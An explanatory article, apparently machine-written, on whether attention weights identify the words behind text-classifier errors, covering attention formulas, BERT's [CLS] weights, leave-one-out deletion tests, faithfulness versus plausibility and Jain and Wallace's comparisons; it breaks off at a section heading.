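# Using attention weights to find the words behind a text classifier's errors, and retraining on what they show

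## Text classifiers and their attention weights

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or flag the sentences in an encyclopedia that need a citation. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labeled texts. For a new text, the network computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one. Many of these networks contain a component called attention, which gives each word of the text a weight between 0 and 1. These weights are easy to extract and display, so people often use them to explain why a classifier chose a label, especially when the label is wrong.

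A misclassification is a text whose output label differs from its correct label. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) give the example of a reviewer's negative comment that a classifier labelled positive: "Spielberg is a great spinner of a yarn ..." They attribute the error to the director's name, which often occurred alongside positive labels in the training data.

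The error here is in the label of the whole sentence. "Spielberg" and "great" have no correct sentiment label in this task, so neither word can be misclassified. We can still ask which words led the classifier to the wrong label, and attention weights seem to offer a readily available way to identify them.

### Attention over a recurrent network

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translation. Earlier networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, whereas this one computed new weights over the parts of the source sentence for each word of the translation. Researchers soon applied the idea to text classifiers.

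A recurrent network processes the words of a text in order and produces a vector, the hidden state $h_t$, at each word $t$. A bidirectional network does this from both ends, so that each hidden state carries information about the words on either side. Attention combines these hidden states into a single vector. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the usual form for a text of $T$ words:

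$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

The first formula gives each word a score $e_t$. Training sets the values of $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The query vector $q$ represents a second input, such as a question about the text. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) explains that when a classifier's only input is the text, developers either train $q$ like any other parameter or leave its term out.

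The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The softmax exaggerates differences, so a word whose score is 2 points higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. The third formula multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and an output layer turns the sum into label probabilities.

The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies the hidden state at a word, and that hidden state also contains some information about the surrounding words. In the Spielberg sentence, a large weight at "great" therefore applies to a vector that may also contain some information about "however".

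### Self-attention in transformers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence altogether. In their network, the transformer, the units are tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own set of weights over the tokens in the text. Three learned linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the computation is

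$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ holds a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax works along each row, so row $i$ contains token $i$'s weights on the values of all tokens, including its own. A text of 25 tokens has 625 weights, in 25 rows that each sum to 1. Here $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. Longer vectors give larger dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores in the softmax nearly stall training, so they divide the scores by $\sqrt{d}$.

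A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own linear maps. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies the result by another matrix, processes each token separately, and passes the resulting vectors to the next layer. By the last layer, a token's vector has therefore been mixed with the others many times.

Much of the research on attention in classifiers uses a transformer called BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built at Google. The base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the large version has 24 layers with 16. BERT cuts text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, adds a separator token, [SEP], at the end, and puts an extra token, [CLS], at the front. The [CLS] token stands for no word. Its vector picks up information from the text through self-attention, and after the last layer the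 classifier uses this vector, and no other, to choose the label:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^\top)$$

Here $C$ is the final [CLS] vector, 768 numbers long in the base model, and $W$ has one row of 768 weights per label. A two-label sentiment classifier therefore needs only 1,536 new weights on top of BERT's 110 million. Developers train all these weights together on labelled texts, a step called fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

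*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this design as the basic way to classify text with an encoder, a transformer such as BERT in which every token can use information from the tokens on both sides. It also reports the criticism that a single [CLS] vector discards useful information held in other tokens and in the middle layers.

### Reading the weights

BERT-base has 144 heads, so a text of 25 tokens produces 90,000 attention weights. A practitioner who wants one number per word has to discard nearly all of them.

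1. Take the last layer, and in it the row of weights that belongs to [CLS]. The classification layer receives only the [CLS] vector, and this row governs the last round of mixing that goes into it.
2. Average the row over the heads of that layer.
3. Merge word pieces. If the tokeniser has cut "didn't" into several tokens, add up their weights.
4. Colour the words, darker for a higher weight.

Wang and colleagues compute their word scores with the first three steps, then aggregate them over a whole collection of texts. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) named the procedure CLS-A in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* and shaded the words in blue. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) still includes the last-layer [CLS] weights as the simplest score, alongside more elaborate ones.

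For the Spielberg sentence, suppose the procedure gives the weights below. They are invented for illustration and come from no model.

| Word | Invented attention weight |
|---|---|
| great | 0.31 |
| Spielberg | 0.22 |
| however | 0.05 |
| didn't | 0.04 |
| all remaining tokens together | 0.38 |

On screen, "great" and "Spielberg" would be dark and the rest of the sentence pale, including "however" and "didn't", which express the reviewer's actual verdict. The classifier may have relied on the praise and failed to account for the reversal. Or it may have learned to associate Spielberg's name with good reviews, as Wang and colleagues hold. These explanations call for different fixes, and the weights are consistent with both. The weights also don't show whether a word pushed the output towards positive or negative. "Didn't", with a weight of 0.04, may have pushed it towards negative, and the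 0.31 on "great" means only that a vector got a large share in a sum. Deleting the words one at a time, a test covered in the next section, can produce a different ranking.

Several choices in the procedure are conventions, and some, such as averaging over heads, affect the result considerably. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that heads often concentrate on different parts of a text, and considers taking the maximum over heads instead of the average. Suppose one head of twelve puts 0.90 on "Spielberg" and the other eleven each put 0.02 on it. The average is 0.09, which would look unremarkable in a heatmap, while the maximum is 0.90. *Learning to Explain* (2026) keeps the heads separate and also records the weights in the opposite direction, from each word to [CLS], so each token has 24 numbers instead of the one in the basic procedure.

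Attention to the separator and punctuation is another problem. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, extracted the weights of BERT-base on 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia and found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. In the last layer, the [CLS] weights were about as spread out as an even split over 49 tokens (entropy 3.89 nats). Their BERT had not been fine-tuned for any classification task, so a sentiment classifier may well behave differently. Still, part of the 0.38 in the table would in practice sit on [SEP], [CLS], the comma and the full stop, and a practitioner has to decide whether to show it, hide it or rescale the rest. Summing the weights of word pieces is the least controversial step. It keeps the total at 1, and Clark and colleagues had to do it for about 8% of the words in one of their datasets.

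Bhan and colleagues tested the coloured texts on people, which is unusual. They asked 100 employees of a data science consultancy to label 100 texts each, with words shaded by CLS-A, by one of two other scoring methods or at random. On film-review sentiment, participants took 10.52 seconds per text with CLS-A and 11.21 with random shading. On action against drama films, they took 10.85 seconds with CLS-A and 12.28 with random shading, but on horror against comedy they were slower with CLS-A, at 9.13 seconds against 8.79. So the colours sometimes help people label a text faster, which suggests that they sometimes fall on words people find telling. An explanation that highlights such words is plausible, but reaction times can't show whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier actually used. The researchers also showed participants only texts that the classifier had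 labelled correctly, so the experiment provides no evidence about its errors.

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on BERT-type models that gave little hope of finding a single layer or head whose attention weights would be a plausible explanation. So the study returned to recurrent networks, which have only one set of weights to read.

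### When the classifier is a generative language model

Many people now classify texts by putting the question to a generative language model. These models are decoders: they predict the next token, and a mask prevents each token from drawing on any token to its right. The developer writes a prompt that contains the text and the possible labels, and looks at the scores (logits) that the model computes for the token that should come next. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific training, gives each label a one-character code, discards the logits of all other tokens and applies a softmax to the remainder. With $z_k$ for the logit of the code for label $k$, and $K$ labels in all,

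$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

When the classifier is a prompted model with no [CLS] token, the natural row to extract is that of the last token in the prompt, because the model computes its answer from that token's vector. That row also spreads its weights over the instruction and the list of labels, leaving only the remainder for the text being classified. These other parts of the prompt can affect the result. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) notes that the result depends on the order in which the prompt lists the labels. A wrong label might therefore have little to do with any word of the text.

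The attention mask also determines which words can affect a token's vector. In BERT, the vector for "great" can include information from "however" at every layer, but in a decoder it can't, because "however" comes later. Only the decoder's vectors from "however" onwards can combine the two halves of the sentence. A weight on "great" therefore refers to a vector with different contents in the two kinds of model.

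Some developers attach a classification layer to a generative model, which makes its arrangement more like BERT's. The match is imperfect because, as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) observes, a decoder's last token has not been trained to summarise a sentence. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) instead pools the vectors of all tokens in all layers, but then no single row of attention weights leads to the output, so the basic procedure has no obvious starting point. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) could add a classification layer only to open-weight models, because their internal vectors are accessible. Attention weights are similarly hard to obtain from a model that its owner offers only as an online service.

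### A real use: flagging sentences on Wikipedia

In *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia*, Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues (2021) built classifiers to detect three kinds of problem sentence: those that need a citation, those that breach the neutral point of view, and those that need clarification. They took their training labels from Wikipedia's editing history. If an editor had added a reference to a sentence, for instance, the earlier version was labelled as needing one. They used sentences from Featured Articles, the site's most carefully reviewed pages, as examples with nothing wrong. The classifiers were recurrent networks with attention of the kind described above.

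The researchers proposed showing editors the weights so that they could decide quickly from the highlighted words without reading the whole sentence. Their paper prints example sentences with the words shaded by weight, in blue where the classifier flagged the sentence correctly (a true positive) and in red where it flagged it wrongly (a false positive). The blue examples are encouraging. For point of view, the weight fell on phrases such as "very popular" and "plotted their massacre", the kind of phrase editors delete under the neutrality policy. For clarification, it fell near where an editor later inserted the missing detail.

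Asthana and colleagues do not comment on the red examples, though these are the ones someone looking for errors would want to understand. One is a plain opening sentence giving Edgar Allan Poe's dates and professions, which the classifier flagged for point of view. On test data labelled in the same way, precision was 0.81 for point of view, 0.75 for clarification and 0.65 for citations, so 19% to 35% of the flags were wrong by the test labels, depending on the category.

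Some of the classifier's flags that are errors according to the test labels may have been right, so it is worth checking that the classifier was wrong before asking which words misled it. Nine experienced Wikipedia editors labelled a sample of edits for the study, and they agreed on point of view barely more than chance would predict (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Alpha was 0.17 for clarification and 0.59 for citations. One of the flagged sentences claims that workers' living standards stagnated despite new legal protections, and an editor could reasonably want to know who says so.

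The study also found that a citation classifier trained only on Featured Articles did poorly on other pages. Asthana and colleagues suspect that it had partly learned sentence length. Most sentences in Featured Articles have 20–40 words, compared with 10–30 in low-quality articles. If their suspicion is right, a heatmap of words could not show the cause, because no particular word is at fault. The heatmap would still shade some word darkest, because the attention weights on every sentence sum to 1.

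### From a weight to a repair

Someone who retrains a classifier because of a heatmap infers an influence from a weight, a fault from the influence, and a repair from the fault. In the Spielberg case, they would conclude from the high weight on "Spielberg" that the word pushed the output towards positive. They would then conclude that the classifier must have learned to treat the director's name as evidence of a good review, which is a fault because the name doesn't determine the verdict. Finally, they would expect fewer such errors after adding training examples in which Spielberg's films get bad reviews, or after changing the training objective or the model.

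Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. Jain and Wallace observed in 2019 that the first was a common assumption that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally evaluated. The second can fail even when a word did influence the output. "Great" may also have pushed the output in the wrong direction, but a sentiment classifier that ignored "great" would be worse. The third has to be tested by retraining, but a lower error rate would not prove the diagnosis correct, since extra examples can lower the error rate even if the diagnosis was mistaken.

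## What makes a word responsible for a misclassification

The most direct way to find out whether a word led a classifier to the wrong label is to remove the word and run the classifier again. The outputs are easiest to compare in log-odds, the logarithm of a label's probability divided by the combined probability of all other labels. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and higher probabilities give positive values. If $\hat{y}$ is the label that the classifier chose for a text $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the same text without the word $w$, the effect of the word is

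$$\Delta(w) = \log\frac{p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{1-p(\hat{y}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat{y}\mid x_{-w})}{1-p(\hat{y}\mid x_{-w})}$$

A word is influential if this effect is well above or well below 0. When the chosen label is wrong, an influential word with a positive effect is also a responsible word, because removing it reduces support for the wrong label. The leave-one-out test repeats the calculation for every word in the text.

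Raw probabilities are less suitable because they barely change near 0 and 1. A word with an effect of 1 lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, but it lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.97. With three or more labels, a wrong label can also remain the most probable with a probability below 0.5, so comparing it with the correct label alone makes more sense.

### Deleting words from the Spielberg sentence

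The log-odds below are invented, like the attention weights beside them, which come from the earlier table.

| Version of the sentence | Attention weight of the removed word | Log-odds of "positive" | Effect of the word | Output label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | +0.8 | – | positive |
| Without "Spielberg" | 0.22 | −0.5 | +1.3 | negative |
| Without "great" | 0.31 | +0.1 | +0.7 | positive |
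| Without "didn't" | 0.04 | +1.6 | −0.8 | positive |

"Great" has the highest attention weight, but "Spielberg" is the only word whose removal flips the label. Both words are responsible for the error because both support the wrong label, and "Spielberg" supports it almost twice as strongly. "Didn't" has a slightly larger effect than "great", despite its attention weight of 0.04, but it isn't responsible because it supports the correct label.

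The minimum effect a word must have to count as responsible for the error is a convention. An effect of 0.7 is substantial here because the wrong label has a margin of only 0.8, but it would hardly matter if the log-odds had started at +6.

Removing "didn't" also changes the sentence's meaning. "This time he just do it for me" is ungrammatical, but it reads more like praise, so a good classifier should rate it more positively. The "wrong label" in the definition therefore always means the label that is wrong for the original text.

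Replacing a word instead of deleting it keeps the sentence grammatical and allows a narrower test. Suppose we replace "Spielberg" with another director's name and the log-odds stay at +0.8. The classifier would then be responding to any name in that position, which would cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation that it had learned to link Spielberg with good reviews.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the leave-one-out test to look for the causes of errors in recurrent networks that sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is removed. The score is negative if the classifier does better without the word. A score of −0.90 means that removing the word cuts the negative log-likelihood by 90%, as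 when the probability of the correct label rises from 0.10 to 0.79.

For their best network, the word with the most negative score was "revelatory" (−0.90), in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence labeled negative. Another was "skip" (−0.83), in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Both words usually indicate sentiment, but the network gave too little weight to "flat, but" and failed to capture that the second reviewer recommends skipping work, not the film. Like "great", they are responsible words that the classifier should keep using. A responsible word is not necessarily a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data without determining it.

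### When single deletions mislead

Sometimes either of two words is enough to produce the wrong label. Take an invented negative review: "The poster promises a superb, masterly thriller. The poster is wrong." Suppose the log-odds of "positive" are +2.0 with both adjectives, +1.8 with either one alone and −0.6 with neither. Deleting one adjective lowers the log-odds by only 0.2, so neither word would count as responsible under the leave-one-out test, although deleting both lowers the log-odds by 2.6 and corrects the label.

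Li and colleagues also proposed a method that handles such cases. It looks for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label:

$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{x-D} \neq L_x$$

Here $D$ is the set of removed words, $L_x$ is the label of the complete text and $L_{x-D}$ is the label of what remains. Checking every set is feasible for a sentence but not for a longer text. The 18 words of the Spielberg sentence form 262,144 sets, while the hotel reviews that Li and colleagues used averaged 120 words, which form about $10^{36}$. They therefore approximated the search by training a second network to choose the words, rewarding it when the label changed, and more if it had removed fewer words. Error analysis also needs a stricter condition, because with five possible ratings the label can change from one wrong answer to another.

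Other errors involve a phrase whose words must be read together. If a classifier labels "The film is not bad" as negative, deleting "bad" will probably weaken the error and deleting "not" will probably make it worse. By the definition, "bad" is responsible, but the main failure is that the classifier didn't combine the two words. Replacing "not bad" with "good" is a more useful test here. If the label becomes positive, the classifier can handle the opinion and had trouble only with its wording.

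The difficulty affects any method that gives each word one score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that a heatmap depends on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Several scoring methods, including raw attention, tended to highlight "positive" or a word next to it and miss the phrase. Huang and Chan's own method highlighted the phrase, but they chose the example.

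Irony is harder still, because no word or short phrase carries it. In one sentence from Li and colleagues, "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" is to expect less of it. Their network did better without "best" (−0.80), so "best" counts as responsible. But the sentence is just as ironic without it, and the deletion doesn't show whether the advice to expect less affected the network's prediction. Feng, Lin and Ma (2023), in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*, show a misclassified sentence with an ironic "better" and "free". Those words had the highest attention weights, while "leave", which Feng and colleagues consider the critical word, had little weight. In the training sentences they print, "better" and "free" appear in positive texts.

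The "leave" example is also a case of neglect, in which the classifier ignores a word it should have used. Feng and colleagues give other examples from a film-review test set. In one, the classifier gave little weight to "drowsy", which was rare in the training data. In another it gave more weight to "between" than to "romantic" and "doesn't", and in two more it overlooked "but". If a classifier ignores a word entirely, deleting the word doesn't change the output, so its effect is 0 and it is neither influential nor responsible. The classifier could still have avoided the error by using the word, but deletion can't reveal this because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

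A word the classifier neglected shows up in the attention weights only as a low weight. In the Spielberg heatmap, "didn't" is pale, but so are "of" and "a", which should be, so someone who knows the correct label and understands the sentence has to notice which pale word should be dark. Even then, a low weight may not mean that the classifier ignored the word, since "didn't" has an effect of −0.8 in the invented numbers. Substituting another word is a partial check. If replacing "drowsy" with "boring" corrects the label, the classifier probably has trouble with the rare word but can use a common one in the same place.

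### Errors without a responsible word

Some errors have no responsible word in any useful sense. The simplest case is when the gold label, which a human supplied, is wrong. If someone has marked an enthusiastic review as negative, the leave-one-out test will identify the words of praise as responsible, though the classifier was right to treat them as positive. Labels can also be debatable, as some of the Wikipedia labels were. In the list from Li and colleagues, "by-the-books" has a score of −0.82 in a sentence that describes a film as "a fairly by-the-books blend of action and romance" and some of its comedy as unintentional. The gold label is positive, but plenty of readers would call that sentence lukewarm.

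A classifier can also make an error because it lacks knowledge. To see that "the funniest film since Schindler's List" is an insult, a reader has to know that *Schindler's List* is about the Holocaust. A classifier without that knowledge would reasonably label the sentence "positive", and deleting "funniest" might well flip the label. But "funniest" has its usual meaning here, and the classifier is missing a fact that isn't in the text. The leave-one-out test, like a heatmap, always ranks some word first, even when no word is responsible for the error.

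### What deletion does to the text

A more general weakness of deletion is that it creates texts unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if removing a word changes a trained classifier's output, the removal clearly caused the change. But people expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and on an unfamiliar input the output also depends on chance factors such as the network's random initialisation.

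They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word means replacing it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Every score then depends on the classifier's output for a lone mask token, an input it never saw while learning the task. Two classifiers trained on the same data could produce different outputs for that input, and they would then give different scores to the same word.

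Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words:

- cutting them out of the text
- replacing them with the mask token
- setting their vectors to zero
- blocking all attention to them
- averaging the outputs over plausible substitutes from a language model

To compare ways of removing words, researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Every method removed the same tokens, so a larger drop in accuracy indicated that a method's inputs were less familiar to the model. Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. On film-review sentences, cutting words out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did, and zero vectors lowered BERT's by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Accuracy with substitutes from a language model was regularly more than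 10 points below that of the best method, even though these substitutes ought to give the most natural texts. A leave-one-out test removes far less than 20% of most texts, so the distortion is probably smaller there, but the results suggest repeating an important deletion with a second removal method.

As a remedy, they added a second copy of each training text with the same label but only 5–50% of its tokens. Classifiers trained this way lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average across six datasets, but were up to 22.9 points more accurate on reduced texts. The choice of removal method then made almost no difference. However, retraining produces a different classifier, which may not make the same errors as the one being diagnosed.

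### Controlling how much of the text remains

Researchers also use deletion to evaluate attribution methods, procedures that score every word for its effect on a prediction. If a method's scores are good, removing its high-scoring words should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping mainly those words should change it little (sufficiency). To avoid harsh all-or-nothing deletions, a 2024 proposal by Zhao and Shan keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to its score. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the vector of token $i$ and $s_i$ for its score between 0 and 1,

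$$\mathbf{x}'_i = e_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

so $e_i$ is 1 with probability $s_i$ and otherwise 0, which sets the vector to zero. The comprehensiveness version keeps each token with probability $1-s_i$ instead. Both versions measure how far the model's output probabilities move, relative to how far they move when every vector is zero.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, which by itself preserves the output better. On film reviews classified by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a generative language model, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and attention weights kept 17. Random scores achieved a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention weights.

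Their correction raises all scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average reaches a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Four tokens with scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01 have an average score of 0.35. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Their order stays the same, but their average rises to 0.5, so half the tokens are kept on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the methods over the whole range. With this control, random scores came last for sufficiency on the film reviews, both with Llama and a second model, Mistral.

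Even in the controlled results, the attribution methods did better than random scores only at targets above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest. They also concede that texts with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural ones, so the correction makes comparisons between methods fairer but doesn't solve the problem that Hase and colleagues describe.

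Deleting a word removes its content, but it also changes the attention weights among the remaining words. Huang and Chan therefore propose a variant that stores the weights from the original text and reuses them after the deletion. If an effect disappears in that variant, the word mattered mainly because it changed the attention given to other words.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Deletion is imperfect, but checking whether a heatmap's highlighted words make sense can't replace it, because an explanation can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell how the model had decided wouldn't need an explanation.

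They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, so they would make better decisions with the heatmaps than without them, even though the heatmaps would contain no information about how the classifier works.

The distinction matters especially for misclassified texts. A rationale is the set of words a human annotator marks as the reason for a label. It supports the correct label, but the classifier chose another one. In the Spielberg sentence, an annotator would probably mark "didn't do it for me". A heatmap highlighting those words would look sensible but hide the influence of "Spielberg". Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a counterexample to any method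 is easy to find. A method might be faithful enough for one task or group of similar texts but not for another, so it makes sense to run deletions on the particular errors someone wants to repair.

Attention weights don't always look plausible either. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2021) compared a recurrent network's attention weights with human annotations. The network had to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The comparison covered only pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, about 3,000 in the test data. Annotators had highlighted 18% of the words, mostly nouns and verbs, but the network's attention fell largely on punctuation, determiners and other words with little content.

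A simple score of each word's similarity to the words of the other sentence matched the human choices much more closely, with a correlation of about 0.52. Nguyen and colleagues also used this score, with a cut-off of 0.5, as the reference for judging both the human highlights and the attention weights. The highlights had an area under the curve of 0.63 and the attention weights 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that raw attention is only loosely related to a plausible explanation.

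The study doesn't show that the weights were unfaithful. In this dataset, words about animals and the outdoors are more common in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, so a network may rely on words that no annotator would mark. Nguyen and colleagues note that attention weights that faithfully reflected this reliance would look implausible to anyone unaware of it. A high weight on "the" may also be partly due to the neighbouring words, because the hidden state for "the" contains information about them.

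## Whether a high attention weight means an influential word

A leave-one-out test deletes each word in turn and reruns the classifier, whereas a single run produces all the attention weights. If both ranked the words in the same order, the weights could replace the test. They might agree because attention multiplies each hidden state by its weight, so a state with a large weight makes up more of the vector that the output layer receives, and the word at that position should have more effect on the label.

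The arithmetic of a small classifier shows what this argument leaves out. The two-label networks that Jain and Wallace studied compute a probability from the combined vector $h_\alpha$ with a single list of output weights, $\theta$. Leaving aside any constant term, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

$s_t$ is the log-odds that the classifier would output if all its attention were on position $t$. Suppose $s_t$ in the Spielberg sentence is +2.0 at "great", +4.0 at "Spielberg" and −10 at "didn't" (these numbers are also invented). With the weights from the earlier table (0.31, 0.22 and 0.04), the three positions contribute +0.62, +0.88 and −0.40. "Spielberg" contributes more than "great" despite its lower weight, and "didn't" lowers the log-odds, but a heatmap shows neither fact because it displays $\alpha_t$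 without $s_t$.

Anyone who reads a heatmap as a map of influence is therefore assuming several things at once:

- The values of $s_t$ are similar enough in size for the weights to decide the ranking.
- The hidden state at a position stands for the word at that position.
- Different weights would have given a different output.
- The highlighted words pushed the output towards the label that the classifier chose.

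### Attention compared with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs (a common kind of recurrent network) with one attention layer on seven two-label datasets and on question-answering and sentence-pair tasks. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. The other used the leave-one-out test, scored by how much the output changed, regardless of direction.

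They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The table gives averages over test texts, with a range where the averages for the two labels differ.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, no recurrence |
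|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

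A $\tau$ of 0.34 on SST means that attention and deletion put about 67% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the hockey and baseball posts, a $\tau$ of 0.05 means about 53%. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more in $\tau$ on average, except on the sentence-pair dataset.

Attention and gradients agree far better in the last column, which comes from a simpler network where each hidden state depends only on its own word. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layer weakens the agreement in the other models. Attention weights there apply to hidden states that every word may have influenced, but the heatmap displays them over the original words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this explanation. In all the models it covers, attention weights track the effect of removing a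 hidden state more closely than the effect of removing the word at the same position.

Kendall's $\tau$ is a harsh measure here because it counts the order of the many unimportant words as much as the order of the few important ones. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) calls the resulting correlations misleading and uses Pearson's correlation, which depends mostly on a few large values. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients in an ordinary LSTM was 0.71 on SST and 0.80 on IMDb. Jain and Wallace had anticipated the objection. They argue that noise from unimportant words should also lower both the agreement between gradients and deletion and the figures for the simpler network, but both stay high. They concede that attention may agree well with the other measures on the top few words, though only on those.

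That concession matters here because someone examining an error looks at the darkest words and ignores the rest. The Pearson figures suggest that those words often have large gradients. The figures don't show that deleting the words would change the output, and Jain and Wallace found a weaker link with deletion than with gradients on most of their classification datasets. Nobody has set a threshold for how high the correlation should be, and Jain and Wallace admit that this is subjective.

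### Different weights, same output

If a classifier's label depends on its attention weights, changing those weights should change the output. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of each text fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even when one word had a large weight. The main exception was the diabetes task, where shuffling changed the output for patients with the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that almost unmistakably indicate diabetes.

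The equation above shows how shuffling the weights can have so little effect. Suppose a text has three positions with $s_t$ values of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The weights sum to 1, so any set of weights gives log-odds between 1.9 and 2.1, or a probability between 0.87 and 0.89. A recurrent network can produce such similar values by spreading the evidence from one decisive word over all the hidden states. The position with the largest weight still contributes most to the sum, but moving that weight to another position would barely change the output.

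Jain and Wallace then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. In simplified form, for a text with learned weights $\hat{\alpha}$ and output $\hat{y}$, the search is

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{such that} \quad |\hat{y}(\alpha) - \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})| \leq 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 for identical sets and 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. In every dataset, the search found weights for many texts whose JSD from the original weights was close to that maximum.

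One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The classifier gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, with high attention on "waste". Replacing the attention weights with ones concentrated on "was" also gave 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so a heatmap that highlights "waste" is misleading. Shuffling the attention weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

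Jain and Wallace acknowledge that these searches could return weights that the trained attention component might never compute, and that a prediction may have several good explanations. "Waste" could well be the word that matters, with its influence already present in the hidden state at "was".

### Weights that belong to a whole model

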